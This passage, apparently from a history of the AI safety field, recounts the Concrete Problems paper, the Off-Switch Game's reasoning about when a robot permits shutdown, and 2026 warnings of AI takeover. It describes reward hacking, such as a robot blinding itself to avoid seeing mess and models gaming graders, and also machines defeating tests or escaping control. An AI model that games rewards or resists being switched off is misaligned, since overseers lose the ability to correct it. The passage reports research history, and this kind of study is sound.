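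*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was the most influential attempt. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and at least three had ties to the new field's funders. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt advised Open Philanthropy, Amodei had also helped review applications to FLI, and Paul Christiano held an FLI grant. But the six wrote for colleagues who had no interest in superintelligence. They defined an accident as unintended, harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a real system, and said people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios.

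"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is faster than going around it. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision. Its owner can't check every job, so it has to learn from occasional feedback. It should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting with ways to mop. And what it learned in a factory might be dangerous in an office.

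The vase problem resembles that of the files that Weld and Etzioni's softbot deleted in 1994. Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty on disturbing things, rather than a separate rule for each harm. The obvious version penalises any change to the room from how it started, but a robot with that penalty would also try to stop people from moving the furniture. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Defining that comparison is difficult, but a graduate student can test a definition in a simulated room in an afternoon, whereas nobody could have run such a test on whether a superintelligence would be friendly.

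Omohundro's chess robot also turned into a manageable problem. In *The Off-Switch Game*, which Russell and three Berkeley colleagues presented at a leading AI conference in 2017, a robot is considering an action whose value to its owner, *U*, it does not know. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, an owner who understands the situation will switch it off whenever *U* is negative and otherwise let it go ahead. Waiting is therefore worth the average of whichever is larger, *U* or 0:

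E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 20 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12, because the owner prevents the bad case. So the robot has a reason of its own to leave the switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot is certain what its owner wants, as the chess robot was, and weakens if the owner often presses the switch by mistake. This does not solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence, but it replaces an argument about drives with an inequality that fails under known conditions.

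Work like this could appear at the main conferences, and an ambitious student could build a career on it. The old embarrassment faded slowly. Alexander attended FLI's second conference, at Asilomar in January 2017, and called it partly a "coming-out party" for the field in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). One popular speaker talked about ending the taboo and described a postdoctoral researcher who had worked on AI safety in secret because he feared what his professor might think. Alexander also thought the conference had been very good at convincing everyone that everyone agreed, whether or not they did.

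"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" restated the original concern as five practical research problems, but left part of it out. A researcher could now spend years on cleaning robots without forming an opinion on whether AI might escape human control, and a reader could count all such work as progress on the original problem. Yudkowsky had mainly feared a machine clever enough to defeat the tests people set for it. Only the problem about limited feedback comes close to that fear, and a simulated room is a poor place to study it.

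The new framing also left out politics. Pueyo, an ecologist, complained that researchers treated a hostile superintelligence as a technical failure, and tried to match a machine's goals to its programmer's without questioning the economic system in which the programmer worked. He imagined that they had succeeded, and that companies had machines perfectly aligned with the goal of growth. Competition would then favour the companies that spent least on wages, and eventually on dividends, until even the owners got nothing. He assumed that governments would not intervene, though they might. But he was right that the researchers took it for granted that someone would build such machines, and asked only how to build them well.

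### The subject's standing in 2026

The next large change also followed a surprising advance in AI. Bengio changed his mind because of the months he spent using ChatGPT, and in March 2023 he signed FLI's call for a pause. In May Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. That month both men and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign it.

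In November 2026 Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Forbes Australia reported that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", because training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and the models are learning to game the grading. The cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess has the same fault. Hinton told the audience that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Omohundro had made a similar case in 2008, in a ten-minute talk at a new conference in Memphis.

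Prominent computer scientists still disagree. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies and governments take a long time to reorganise around any invention. They expect people to keep control by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access, and they think planning for superintelligence could lead to harmful policies.

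Their argument is better than Brooks's or Ng's because it doesn't depend on AI remaining weak. A machine that can prove theorems has no power over a hospital until someone connects it to one. But the companies that build the most capable systems are also among the quickest to use them, and already rely on them for most of their programming. Slow adoption by hospitals doesn't protect against a failure that begins inside those companies.
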